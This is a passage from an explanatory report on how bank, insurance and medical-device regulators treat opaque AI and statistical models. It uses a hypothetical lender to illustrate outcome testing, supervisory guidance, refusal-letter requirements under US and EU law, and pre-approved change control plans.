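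The lender could test the current version sooner by running it on loans whose outcomes have just arrived, before it learns from them. But those borrowers applied a year ago and may differ from today's applicants, which is part of the reason to keep updating the model. The lender could also pool the results of all 52 versions. That would provide plenty of loans, but it would test the updating procedure, and one week's bad version could go unnoticed in the average. The version that scores today's applicant has hardly any record of its own, so someone who relies on a self-updating model because of its record is mostly relying on the updating procedure.

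Outcome tests are harder when the events are rare. To tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000, the lender would need about 23,500 cases in each group. If a medical device makes no serious errors in 1,000 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Accuracy can also mislead. On Uddin and Aziz's data, a program that never flagged fraud would be right 96.5% of the time, while their logistic regression, which caught about a third of the fraud, was right 94.5% of the time.

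### The applicants who never got a loan

A larger sample doesn't help with people the lender refuses, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The original model takes off 40 points for having both a low income and high debt, and it refuses everyone who has both. Once the model is in use, the lender stops collecting evidence about that penalty. If the penalty is a mistake, no back-test will reveal it, because back-tests include only borrowers the model approved. A self-updating model has the same gap in its training data and may never correct the mistake.

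The lender could look at loans it made before it introduced the model, or find out whether refused applicants repaid other lenders. But the old loans may be out of date, and the other lenders will have chosen the safer applicants. The most direct test is to approve a random sample of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse and count how many default. Suppose borrowers just above the cut-off default 10% of the time, and the lender believes those it refuses would default 15% of the time. Confirming this would take about 680 trial loans, and if the lender is right, around 100 of them will default.

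## What bank and insurance supervisors now expect

Bank supervisors look at a lender's model risk management, the procedures it uses to develop, validate, monitor and govern its models. They seldom order a lender to run a particular outcome test or switch to a readable model. Many official guidelines on model risk management never mention explainability, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that they imply it, because a firm would struggle to carry out these procedures on a model that nobody understands.

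### How the rules imply explanation without naming it

Guidelines typically call for documentation of a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. The lender's original scoring network takes off an extra 20 points for having both a low income and high debt. Its developers can list the training data and the inputs, but they can't document the extra penalty unless someone has found it.

An independent validator then assesses the model's conceptual soundness, which means whether its design suits its purpose and rests on sensible assumptions. With a hand-built scorecard, the validator can ask the builders why they deduct 10 points for high debt. Nobody chose the network's penalties, so the validator first has to work out what they are. Effective challenge also requires knowing the penalties, because even a validator with plenty of authority can't get a mistaken one removed without knowing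 it exists.

Monitoring depends less on explanation. The lender can see from its repayment records that more borrowers are defaulting than the model predicted, even if it doesn't know why. But according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates also wants firms to monitor whether changing conditions have affected a model's key assumptions, and the lender can only check assumptions it knows about.

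### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced the 2011 US guidance known as SR 11-7. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, retains effective challenge, validation, documentation and monitoring, but leaves banks to fit the effort to their own risks.

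The passage on conceptual soundness matters most for opaque models. In it, the agencies accept that evaluating the theory behind a model is not always the most practical approach, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. The lender could therefore apply SHAP to its network or compare the network with a simpler model.

A bank that relied on benchmarking alone might never explain its model. If the lender compared its network with the five-number formula from the previous section, the scores would be identical, and the formula would explain the network. But if the network predicted defaults better than the formula, the comparison would show that the network had found something useful without showing what it was.

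The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinds a 2021 booklet from the agency's handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the booklet called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use, and instructed examiners to check whether banks' risk ratings took explainability into account. SR 26-2's passage on validation contains nothing as specific.

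SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner could not fault the lender merely for keeping an incomplete list of its models, but could object if it endangered itself by relying on a model it had never tested. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank considers extra controls, such as limits on the model's use.

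The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, which excludes fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. If a manager at the lender had simply decided to refuse everyone with both a low income and high debt, that rule would make the same eight decisions as the network but would probably fall outside the guidance.

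The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) because the agencies consider both new and rapidly changing. If the lender is a large national bank, SR 26-2 covers its scoring network but not the language model that drafts its credit memos. The agencies leave the controls for such tools to each bank's general risk management. As of April, they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

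### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that deals mainly with these excluded systems. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, along with their promise and growing capabilities, rather than machines cleverer than people. The term would include a chatbot that tells customers when a branch opens.

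The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A wrong credit decision is still a credit or compliance problem, whether or not software made it. The strength of a bank's controls could instead depend on what would happen if the system failed, how much authority the bank gave it, and how closely people oversaw it. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

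By this standard, the lender's language model poses a modest risk while a credit officer reads its memos and makes the decision. The risk would be much greater if the lender let the same model send refusals and release loans by itself, even though the technology would be no more complex. SR 26-2, by contrast, treats complexity as adding to a model's inherent risk.

Explainability has a minor place in the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it among the factors a bank may consider when classifying a use, along with whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers. The OCC also recognises that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, but it does not relax any legal duty for that reason. Banks may need to adapt validation and monitoring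 to systems whose outputs vary by chance or whose suppliers update them continuously.

Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. But Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Complying makes sense for the invented lender, which would rather prepare answers to an examiner's likely questions than argue that it had no duty to.

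### State examiners

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and most US banks are far smaller. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state agencies' umbrella group, published an AI framework for examiners. Pape describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

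The state framework also applies to lenders without a bank charter, according to the group's news release, carried by Targeted News Service. It includes generative AI, which PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) presents as a difference from the federal guidance on model risk. By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Firms now face more concrete expectations for documenting how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

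US officials disagree about whether to tighten or loosen supervision. In July, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for lighter supervision of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance.

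The states are the main supervisors of insurers in the US. In March 2026, twelve of them began testing a set of optional examiner questions from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them out as a separate questionnaire. The NAIC lets each state change or add questions. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation* (2026) scheduled a revised version for the autumn and a decision on adopting it for November.

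### Positions outside the United States

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared the positions of other authorities in September 2025. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, finalised its guideline later that month, and it takes effect in May 2027.

| Authority | Document | Position on explainability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), UK | Principles for banks, May 2023 | A lack of explainability makes a model more complex. Users should understand its merits and limitations. |
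| OSFI, Canada | Guideline E-23, draft of November 2023 | Validators should ensure that the relevant people can understand the model. |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Fairness and transparency principles, and a 2024 paper on AI | Customers should be able to ask about AI-driven decisions and request a review. |
| FINMA, Switzerland | Guidance of December 2024 | FINMA looks more closely where a firm has to justify decisions to others. |
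| International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) | Application paper, July 2025 | Insurers should explain outcomes meaningfully, especially those that affect customers or solvency. |
| European Banking Authority (EBA) | Report on capital models, August 2023 | Banks should avoid unnecessary complexity and balance performance against explainability. |

These documents differ in force as well as content. The IAIS advises national supervisors and does not examine insurers itself, and the EBA's report covers only the models that banks use to calculate capital. Bank supervisors in these countries broadly agree that riskier uses need better explanations, and the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, has also linked its expectations to risk. None of the positions in the table sets a minimum level of fidelity for explanations.

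The IAIS goes furthest in describing what to do when an explanation is inadequate. It suggests that an insurer could use only simple systems, use a complex one only to challenge and refine a traditional model, or deploy a complex one with SHAP or LIME while recognising their limitations. If the risks are high and the explanations poor, the insurer could consider a simpler model. The IAIS also allows for very complex systems that an insurer can't make explainable enough, but says the insurer should consider compensating measures, such as better data management and human oversight, and document them.

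### Why opaque models face the heaviest demands

Guidelines let firms spend less effort on less risky models, so firms sort their models into tiers. Suppose the lender rates each model from 1 to 3 for the importance of its use and from 1 to 3 for its complexity, then multiplies the two ratings. Both models decide who gets a loan, so both rate 3 for importance. The five-number formula rates 1 for complexity, giving 3 × 1 = 3, and the neural network rates 3, giving 3 × 3 = 9. The network therefore needs more frequent and more intensive validation, even though both models produce the same eight scores.

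Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the guidelines make explainability matter most for the models that lack it. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on their paper, calls this a regulatory paradox. Applied strictly, the rules would effectively prohibit the most advanced models, some of which might help banks manage risk better.

Tiering has a sensible effect on the invented lender. The formula does the same job as the network with a third of the rating, so the lender has a good reason to drop the network. But if the opaque model is the better one and its high rating requires a fuller explanation, the lender may be unable to supply it, however hard it tries. It could still comply with a demand for more testing, smaller loans or closer monitoring. The assumption that extra scrutiny must mean extra explanation causes more trouble than the tiers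 themselves.

The OCC's overarching principle allows a bank to leave technical sophistication out of the rating. The formula and the network would then fall into the same tier if the lender gave them the same job, authority and human oversight, and the lender would lose its incentive to choose the readable one. The OCC avoids this partly by keeping explainability among the factors a bank may consider.

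### Waivers for models that perform better

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would start by asking developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs in various scenarios. They also propose that a supervisor could allow a model that doesn't fully meet explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and the firm would need safeguards that suit the risk.

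Clear superiority can be hard to establish in lending. Suppose the lender tests its network and a readable model on old loans, with cut-offs set so that each would approve 10,000 borrowers. The two lists differ in only 400 names each. Of the 400 borrowers whom only the network would approve, 45 defaulted, compared with 60 of the 400 whom only the readable model would approve. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time, so the result is promising but not conclusive evidence for the network.

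The proposal also assumes that more complex models perform better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that Canada's OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a research body, have questioned whether they always do. The credit data in the previous section also give reason for doubt, since constraining how a model could use its inputs barely reduced performance on the largest datasets. Waivers seem more promising for fraud detection, where the performance gap between simple and complex models was much wider.

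Judging whether the shortfall is "limited" may be harder still. The proposal acknowledges that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and CDBF also advises caution about this condition. A supervisor could replace the condition with a list of specific questions. For instance, the lender might have to show which changes would reverse each refusal, and whether income and debt interact. Failure to answer one of these questions would be a definite shortfall, and the supervisor could decide whether it mattered.

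The safeguards vary in how much they would achieve. Frequent repeatability testing, perhaps by outsiders, would suit a language model that can give the same applicant different recommendations. The lender's locked network would pass that test every time, even when it was wrong, so testing it under unusual conditions would be more useful.

A circuit breaker, which stops a model automatically in extreme situations, could catch sudden faults. Suppose the network normally approves 60% of 1,000 applicants a week, and the lender sets the breaker to stop it if the weekly rate falls below 55% or rises above 65%. Chance alone would trigger the breaker about once in 15 years. If a software error began recording incomes in the wrong currency, the breaker would probably trip within a week. It would never catch the extra 20-point penalty, because the penalty was there from the start and is already reflected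 in the normal 60% rate.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want firms to be ready to stop using a high-impact model quickly when they find a flaw. The lender would then need a replacement, and a readable model is the obvious choice. Keeping one ready would also give the lender a permanent benchmark for checking whether the network's waiver is still justified. However, a waiver from the supervisor would not remove any duty to give refused applicants reasons.

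### Models that calculate capital

A bank that underestimates the risk of its loans can hold less capital against losses, so supervisors have a particular reason to distrust an opaque model used to calculate capital. Capital rules also require a model's results to be plausible and intuitive. The Dutch supervisors, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, have pointed out that AI sometimes gives unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. Machine learning is already used to calculate capital, for example by the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo for credit risk.

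A complete ban would remove an incentive to develop better models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest two compromises: allowing complex models only for certain risks and loans, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the one that a standard formula gives:

RWA = max(RWA_model, floor × RWA_standard)

Risk-weighted assets (RWA) are a total in which riskier loans count for more. The international Basel III standard sets the floor at 72.5% and applies it to the whole bank, but a single portfolio shows how it works. Suppose the standard formula gives £1,000 million, the bank's model gives £600 million, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the result.

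| Floor | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | £600 million | £48 million |
| 72.5% | £725 million | £58 million |
| 85% | £850 million | £68 million |

With a floor of 85%, the bank would need £68 million whether its model gave £600 million or £100 million. The supervisor no longer has to understand why the model's figure is so low, because that figure doesn't affect the requirement. This protection is useful because banks profit when the figure is too low.

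It also weakens the incentive that the compromise was meant to preserve. If the model is right, the standard formula overstates the portfolio's risk by £400 million. The bank benefits from £275 million of that under the ordinary floor, but only £150 million under the stricter one. Neither floor helps if the standard formula is too low. If the right figure were £1,400 million and the model gave £1,000 million, the result would be well above either floor, and the supervisor could find the mistake only by examining the model.

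### Models from outside suppliers

Firms may have to account for models they have bought but can't inspect. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies still apply the same principles to these models. They consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the design, development data and performance of a model it buys, and to keep checking the model's results.

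Suppose the lender had bought its eight-row scoring model from a supplier that kept the workings secret. The lender could discover the extra penalty for low income with high debt by submitting eight made-up applicants. But it couldn't find out how many such borrowers were in the training data, so it couldn't tell whether the penalty arose by chance from a small sample. To check, it would need either the supplier's figures or enough repayment records of its own.

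Authorities differ on what should happen when the supplier won't help. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the 2011 US guidance allowed banks to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds). Japan's supervisor accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. The UAE's central bank, by contrast, considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

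Taken literally, the UAE's standard would exclude almost every large language model, because the firms that use them don't know exactly how the developers trained them. The Japanese approach is more workable, but it could reward secrecy, because a supplier that discloses less leaves its customers with less to validate. A lender can counter this by insisting, before it signs a contract, on the right to run tests and see the development data. In the EU, a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI includes a standard form for documenting their models.

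Several models may depend on the same supplier. If the lender's credit score and fraud filter both use one company's income estimates, an error in those estimates would affect both. SR 26-2 treats such shared dependencies as part of a bank's aggregate model risk, which a validator could miss by examining each model separately.

### Doubts about human review

When a firm can't explain a model well enough, supervisors often suggest human oversight. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Which one a bank needs may depend on the consequences of the system's decisions, how many it makes and how easily the bank can reverse a mistake.

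Some officials doubt that a human in the loop is the right safeguard. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, think it is more important that firms retain overall accountability, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

The volume of applications is one reason to share their doubts. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a week and officers spend ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 167 hours, or more than four full-time jobs. At one minute each, the reviews take less than half a full-time job, but the officer has time to read only the score and a summary. The lender could describe either arrangement as human review.

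More time would not necessarily solve the problem. Human oversight can be a poor substitute for explainability, because the reviewer may need the explanation that is missing. It works better when the reviewer has information the model wasn't given. For example, the reviewer might call the applicant and learn that the "new job" is a promotion at the same company.

The lender can measure whether its officers catch the model's mistakes. It could take copies of 50 old applications, replace the correct recommendation in each with a wrong one, and mix them with the officers' normal work. If the officers correct only ten, they catch about 20% of such errors, or between 10% and 34% allowing for chance. A 99% approval rate for the model's recommendations would not show whether officers catch mistakes, since they might have agreed because the model was right or because they had stopped checking.

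Accountability does not detect errors by itself either, but a named executive who has to answer for the lender's decisions, including those no officer reviewed, has a reason to run the test and act on a bad result.

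## Decisions that must be explained to the person affected

Even with a waiver from its supervisor, the hypothetical lender would have to tell the applicant why it turned them down. Credit and data protection laws require this, and authorities and courts enforce the requirement even when the model is opaque.

### What a US refusal notice must contain

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must come with either specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. Under a passage of Regulation B quoted in a post on the bankers' forum BankersOnline,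 the lender can't just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score, so "You scored 15 and needed 40" would not be enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation, and its *Comment for 1002.9* is the official commentary on these notices. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "time in current job" without adding that the time was too short. But the lender can't omit a principal reason just because the applicant might not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. For example, if the age of an applicant's car was a main reason for a low score, the notice must list it.

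The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If the lender refused the loan because of the model's score, a notice citing a factor the model doesn't use, such as a short credit history, would break the rule. If a credit officer reviewed a borderline score and refused the loan, the notice would need reasons from both the score and the officer's review.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on information from outside sources. If the debt figure came from a credit report, the lender must disclose that it used one, but that disclosure does not count as a reason under ECOA. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing their rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

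### From attributions to stated reasons

A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor, so a lender can compare an applicant's points with other people's. The CFPB lets the lender list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The lender may use another method if the results are substantially similar.

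The lender's neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, but the lender could use SHAP values instead if it calculated them against one of these groups. Suppose again that each of the eight rows of the original table has one applicant. The two who only just passed scored 45.

| Comparison group | Low income | High debt | New job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who only just passed | −15 | −15 | 0 |
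| All applicants | −12.5 | −12.5 | −2.5 |

The new job gets zero in the first row because both people who only just passed also have new jobs. With either group, the lender would list income and debt as its main reasons.

Fixing the comparison group removes much of the freedom that SHAP otherwise gives a lender. Under the CFPB's methods, the lender can't keep debt out of the letter by comparing the applicant with one borrower who also has high debt. However, "substantially similar" has no numerical definition, and if a lender has thirty inputs, its third or fourth reason could depend on which group it used.

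The lender also has to describe each input in words. That is easy for income, but an input such as "change in average balance over 90 days" has no familiar name. Calling it "income" would be easier to understand but inaccurate.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on these problems. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons in their notices even when their decisions are based on complex algorithms. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders using AI cannot rely on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if the listed reasons do not accurately identify the real ones.

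The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that such withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but that it has decided it should not enforce or rely on the guidance.

The circulars interpreted a duty that already existed. According to a copy of Regulation B on the website CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, lenders still do not satisfy the requirement by ticking a listed reason if they did not use that factor. An opaque model is therefore no better an excuse than it was in 2022, though the CFPB may be less inclined to pursue lenders. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October over the CFPB's decision to remove or narrow three of the regulation's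 other protections.

### Meaningful information in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

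In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Otherwise the lender could have said that its staff made the decision, and the agency could have said that it hadn't made one. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the judgment left open how much information people could demand.

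The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained its assessment properly. The city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, so CK went back to court.

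An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU ruled that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, and the agency had to explain the calculation however complex it was. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the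 score she had received, the agency had to explain that too.

By this standard, it would not be enough for the hypothetical lender to send the refused applicant the parameters of its three-unit network. The lender's table of eight scores might be acceptable, because it is short and shows how the applicant's circumstances affected the result.

### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold its method as a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data in such cases. The CJEU rejected such a general exclusion. A firm that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted.

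CK might therefore never see the formula, but someone independent could compare it with the explanation she received. Bordt and colleagues found that refusal letters lacked such a check. The check works only if the authority or court has the time and expertise to do it.

A lender that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to prefer counterfactual explanations, because each one reveals little about a model with many inputs. This protects the invented lender less, because its model is so small. A rival might see one letter to each of the two kinds of refused applicant, with each letter listing every change that would have been enough on its own. The rival could then work out all eight decisions by assuming that having fewer problems never hurts an applicant.

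### Article 86 and its start date

If a credit officer refuses someone credit after reading a model's score, the decision may fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many such cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask a firm to explain the main elements of a decision and the role that a high-risk AI system played in it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

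Whether lenders have to comply yet is less clear. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, kept that general start date and did not amend Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but a lender could plausibly argue that it covers no credit model until the classification rules apply.

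Some lenders could wait even longer, because the Omnibus generally exempts systems already in use by the new date until their design changes significantly. A locked credit model could remain exempt for years. For a self-updating model, it is less clear whether a long series of parameter updates ever amounts to a change in design.

### The UK and Colorado

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in more cases, while keeping people's rights to be informed, to obtain human intervention and to challenge the decision. The ICO advises firms to avoid black-box models when they process social or demographic data. It thinks lenders largely have to use transparent systems to meet the standards for justifying loan decisions. A firm that uses a black-box model anyway should tell the people affected that its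 explanation tools give only a partial explanation. The ICO also found that banks and insurers increasingly use black-box models as "challengers", to test or improve the transparent models they apply to customers.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks must also show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's definition of financial services expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection. A full list of the data could reveal an error that a notice giving two main reasons would miss, but it wouldn't show which items mattered to the decision.

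### Two versions of one letter

Suppose the lender's model counts an income below £35,000 as low and a debt above £20,000 as high. A letter based on attributions could be very short:

> We have refused your application. The main reasons were your income and your existing debt.

A letter based on counterfactuals would be more practical:

> We have refused your application. We would have approved it if your income had been at least £35,000, or if your debt had been no more than £20,000, with everything else unchanged.

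The table shows how each letter would probably fare if the lender had to meet all four standards.

| Standard | Attribution letter | Counterfactual letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation B: specific, accurate principal reasons | Meets it | Meets it, but would fail if it gave only one of the two changes |
| GDPR: how the firm used the person's data | Too thin, because it doesn't show how income and debt affected the result | Close to what the CJEU suggested, but omits the data on the new job |
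| AI Act: the system's role and the decision's main elements | Omits the role | Omits the role |
| Colorado: all the data used | Incomplete | Incomplete |

The attribution letter satisfies US law without telling the applicant that a change in either income or debt would have been enough. The counterfactual letter provides this information, but someone who read it might not realise that the model also considers how long they have been in their job. A combined letter would do better:

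> An automated model scored your application using your income (£30,000), your existing debt (£25,000) and your time in your current job (four months). No member of staff reviewed the result. We refused your application mainly because of your income and your debt, which count more heavily together than separately. On 3 March, we would have approved it if your income had been at least £35,000 or your debt had been no more than £20,000, with everything else unchanged.

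This takes four sentences because the model has only three inputs. With thirty, the lender would have to list the data on a separate page and choose which of many counterfactuals to include.

### Which version the letter must describe

Regulation B concerns factors "actually considered or scored", and the CJEU refers to principles "actually applied". Both phrases point to the version of the model that made the decision, even if the lender has replaced it before writing the letter.

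A self-updating model can change between the refusal and the notice, which a US lender has 30 days to send. Suppose the original version refuses the applicant, the model drops the extra penalty ten days later, and the lender then generates the letter from the new version. An attribution letter would still correctly give income and debt as the main reasons, but only by luck. A counterfactual letter would misdescribe the refusal, because under the new version the applicant would have to remove two of the three differences.

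In the EU, a request for an explanation can come long after the decision. CK was refused before October 2019, and the CJEU was still deciding what the agency owed her in February 2025. A lender that deleted its old model versions after a year could not have answered her reliably. A lender whose model changes every week also could not produce the Vienna expert's list of scores, because each week's scores would come from a different calculation rule.

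If an accurate letter becomes outdated, the lender probably owes the applicant nothing under these rules. Regulation B, the GDPR's right of access and Article 86 of the EU AI Act all require an explanation of a decision already made, but none requires the lender to keep its advice valid. The CFPB's commentary doesn't even require a lender to keep a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, open for any particular length of time. An applicant who follows the old advice and is rejected again is entitled only to a new notice with new reasons.

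Wording such as "You will be approved if your income reaches £35,000" sounds like a promise, and a lender that broke it might face a claim under contract or consumer protection law. The combined letter avoids this problem by giving a date and describing what the lender would have done. This wording protects the lender better than the applicant, so the letter should also warn that the model may change.

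### Who benefits from a right to an explanation

CK's case supports both critics and defenders of individual explanations. Critics object that such rights leave the work of challenging a decision to the person least able to do it. CK had to pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract through several courts, and more than five years after a final decision in her favour, judges were still working out what the agency had to tell her. Most refused applicants would give up much sooner. They also see only their own case, so even with a perfect explanation they couldn't know whether the lender treats women worse than men with similar finances. That is a reason to make firms justify their models to public authorities as well, as Gillis and Simons proposed.

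The usual reply is that people can't use their other rights without an explanation. In a manual for businesses, the Sozialministerium (2025) says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. CK's persistence also revealed that she had been refused despite a good score. An applicant may know facts that no supervisor could find in the lender's files, such as having paid off a debt before applying. With that one correction, the refused applicant would have scored 45.

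Relying on individuals to find such errors would still leave most of them undiscovered. Suppose the lender refuses 400 people a week, 2% of the refusals rest on a mistake in the data, and 5% of the people affected notice and complain. People would report about 21 of the 416 mistakes made each year. Automatic notices should reveal more errors than explanations given only on request, because people don't have to know about their right to an explanation to benefit.

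Each complaint can also help people who didn't complain. If the refused applicant shows that the lender's debt records were two months out of date, a supervisor can have the lender correct the records and rescore everyone it refused because of them. The applicant could not have found those people, and without the complaint the supervisor might not have known to look for them.

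## Approving a model's future changes in advance

A supervisor and a firm can agree in advance which updates the firm's model may undergo and which tests each update must pass. The firm can then release those updates without asking again, even if nobody can fully explain what a particular update did. Refusal letters and complaints, by contrast, deal with decisions a model has already made.

US medical device law has a detailed version of this arrangement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices before companies sell them, and a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

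The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and updates a version from 4 December 2024. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that it is not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency also plans to finalise broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been a draft since January 2025. Other countries may follow, as an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how its members could adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

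### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins by describing the proposed changes. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data to improve accuracy, accepting images from a new make of scanner, and adapting the device to a particular group of patients within the original population. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will make each change, and whether every device will get the same change or each hospital's copy will adapt separately.

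Next comes the modification protocol, which has four components:

1. Data management: how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test data away from the developers.
2. Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining.
3. Performance evaluation: the tests, and the results an update must achieve.
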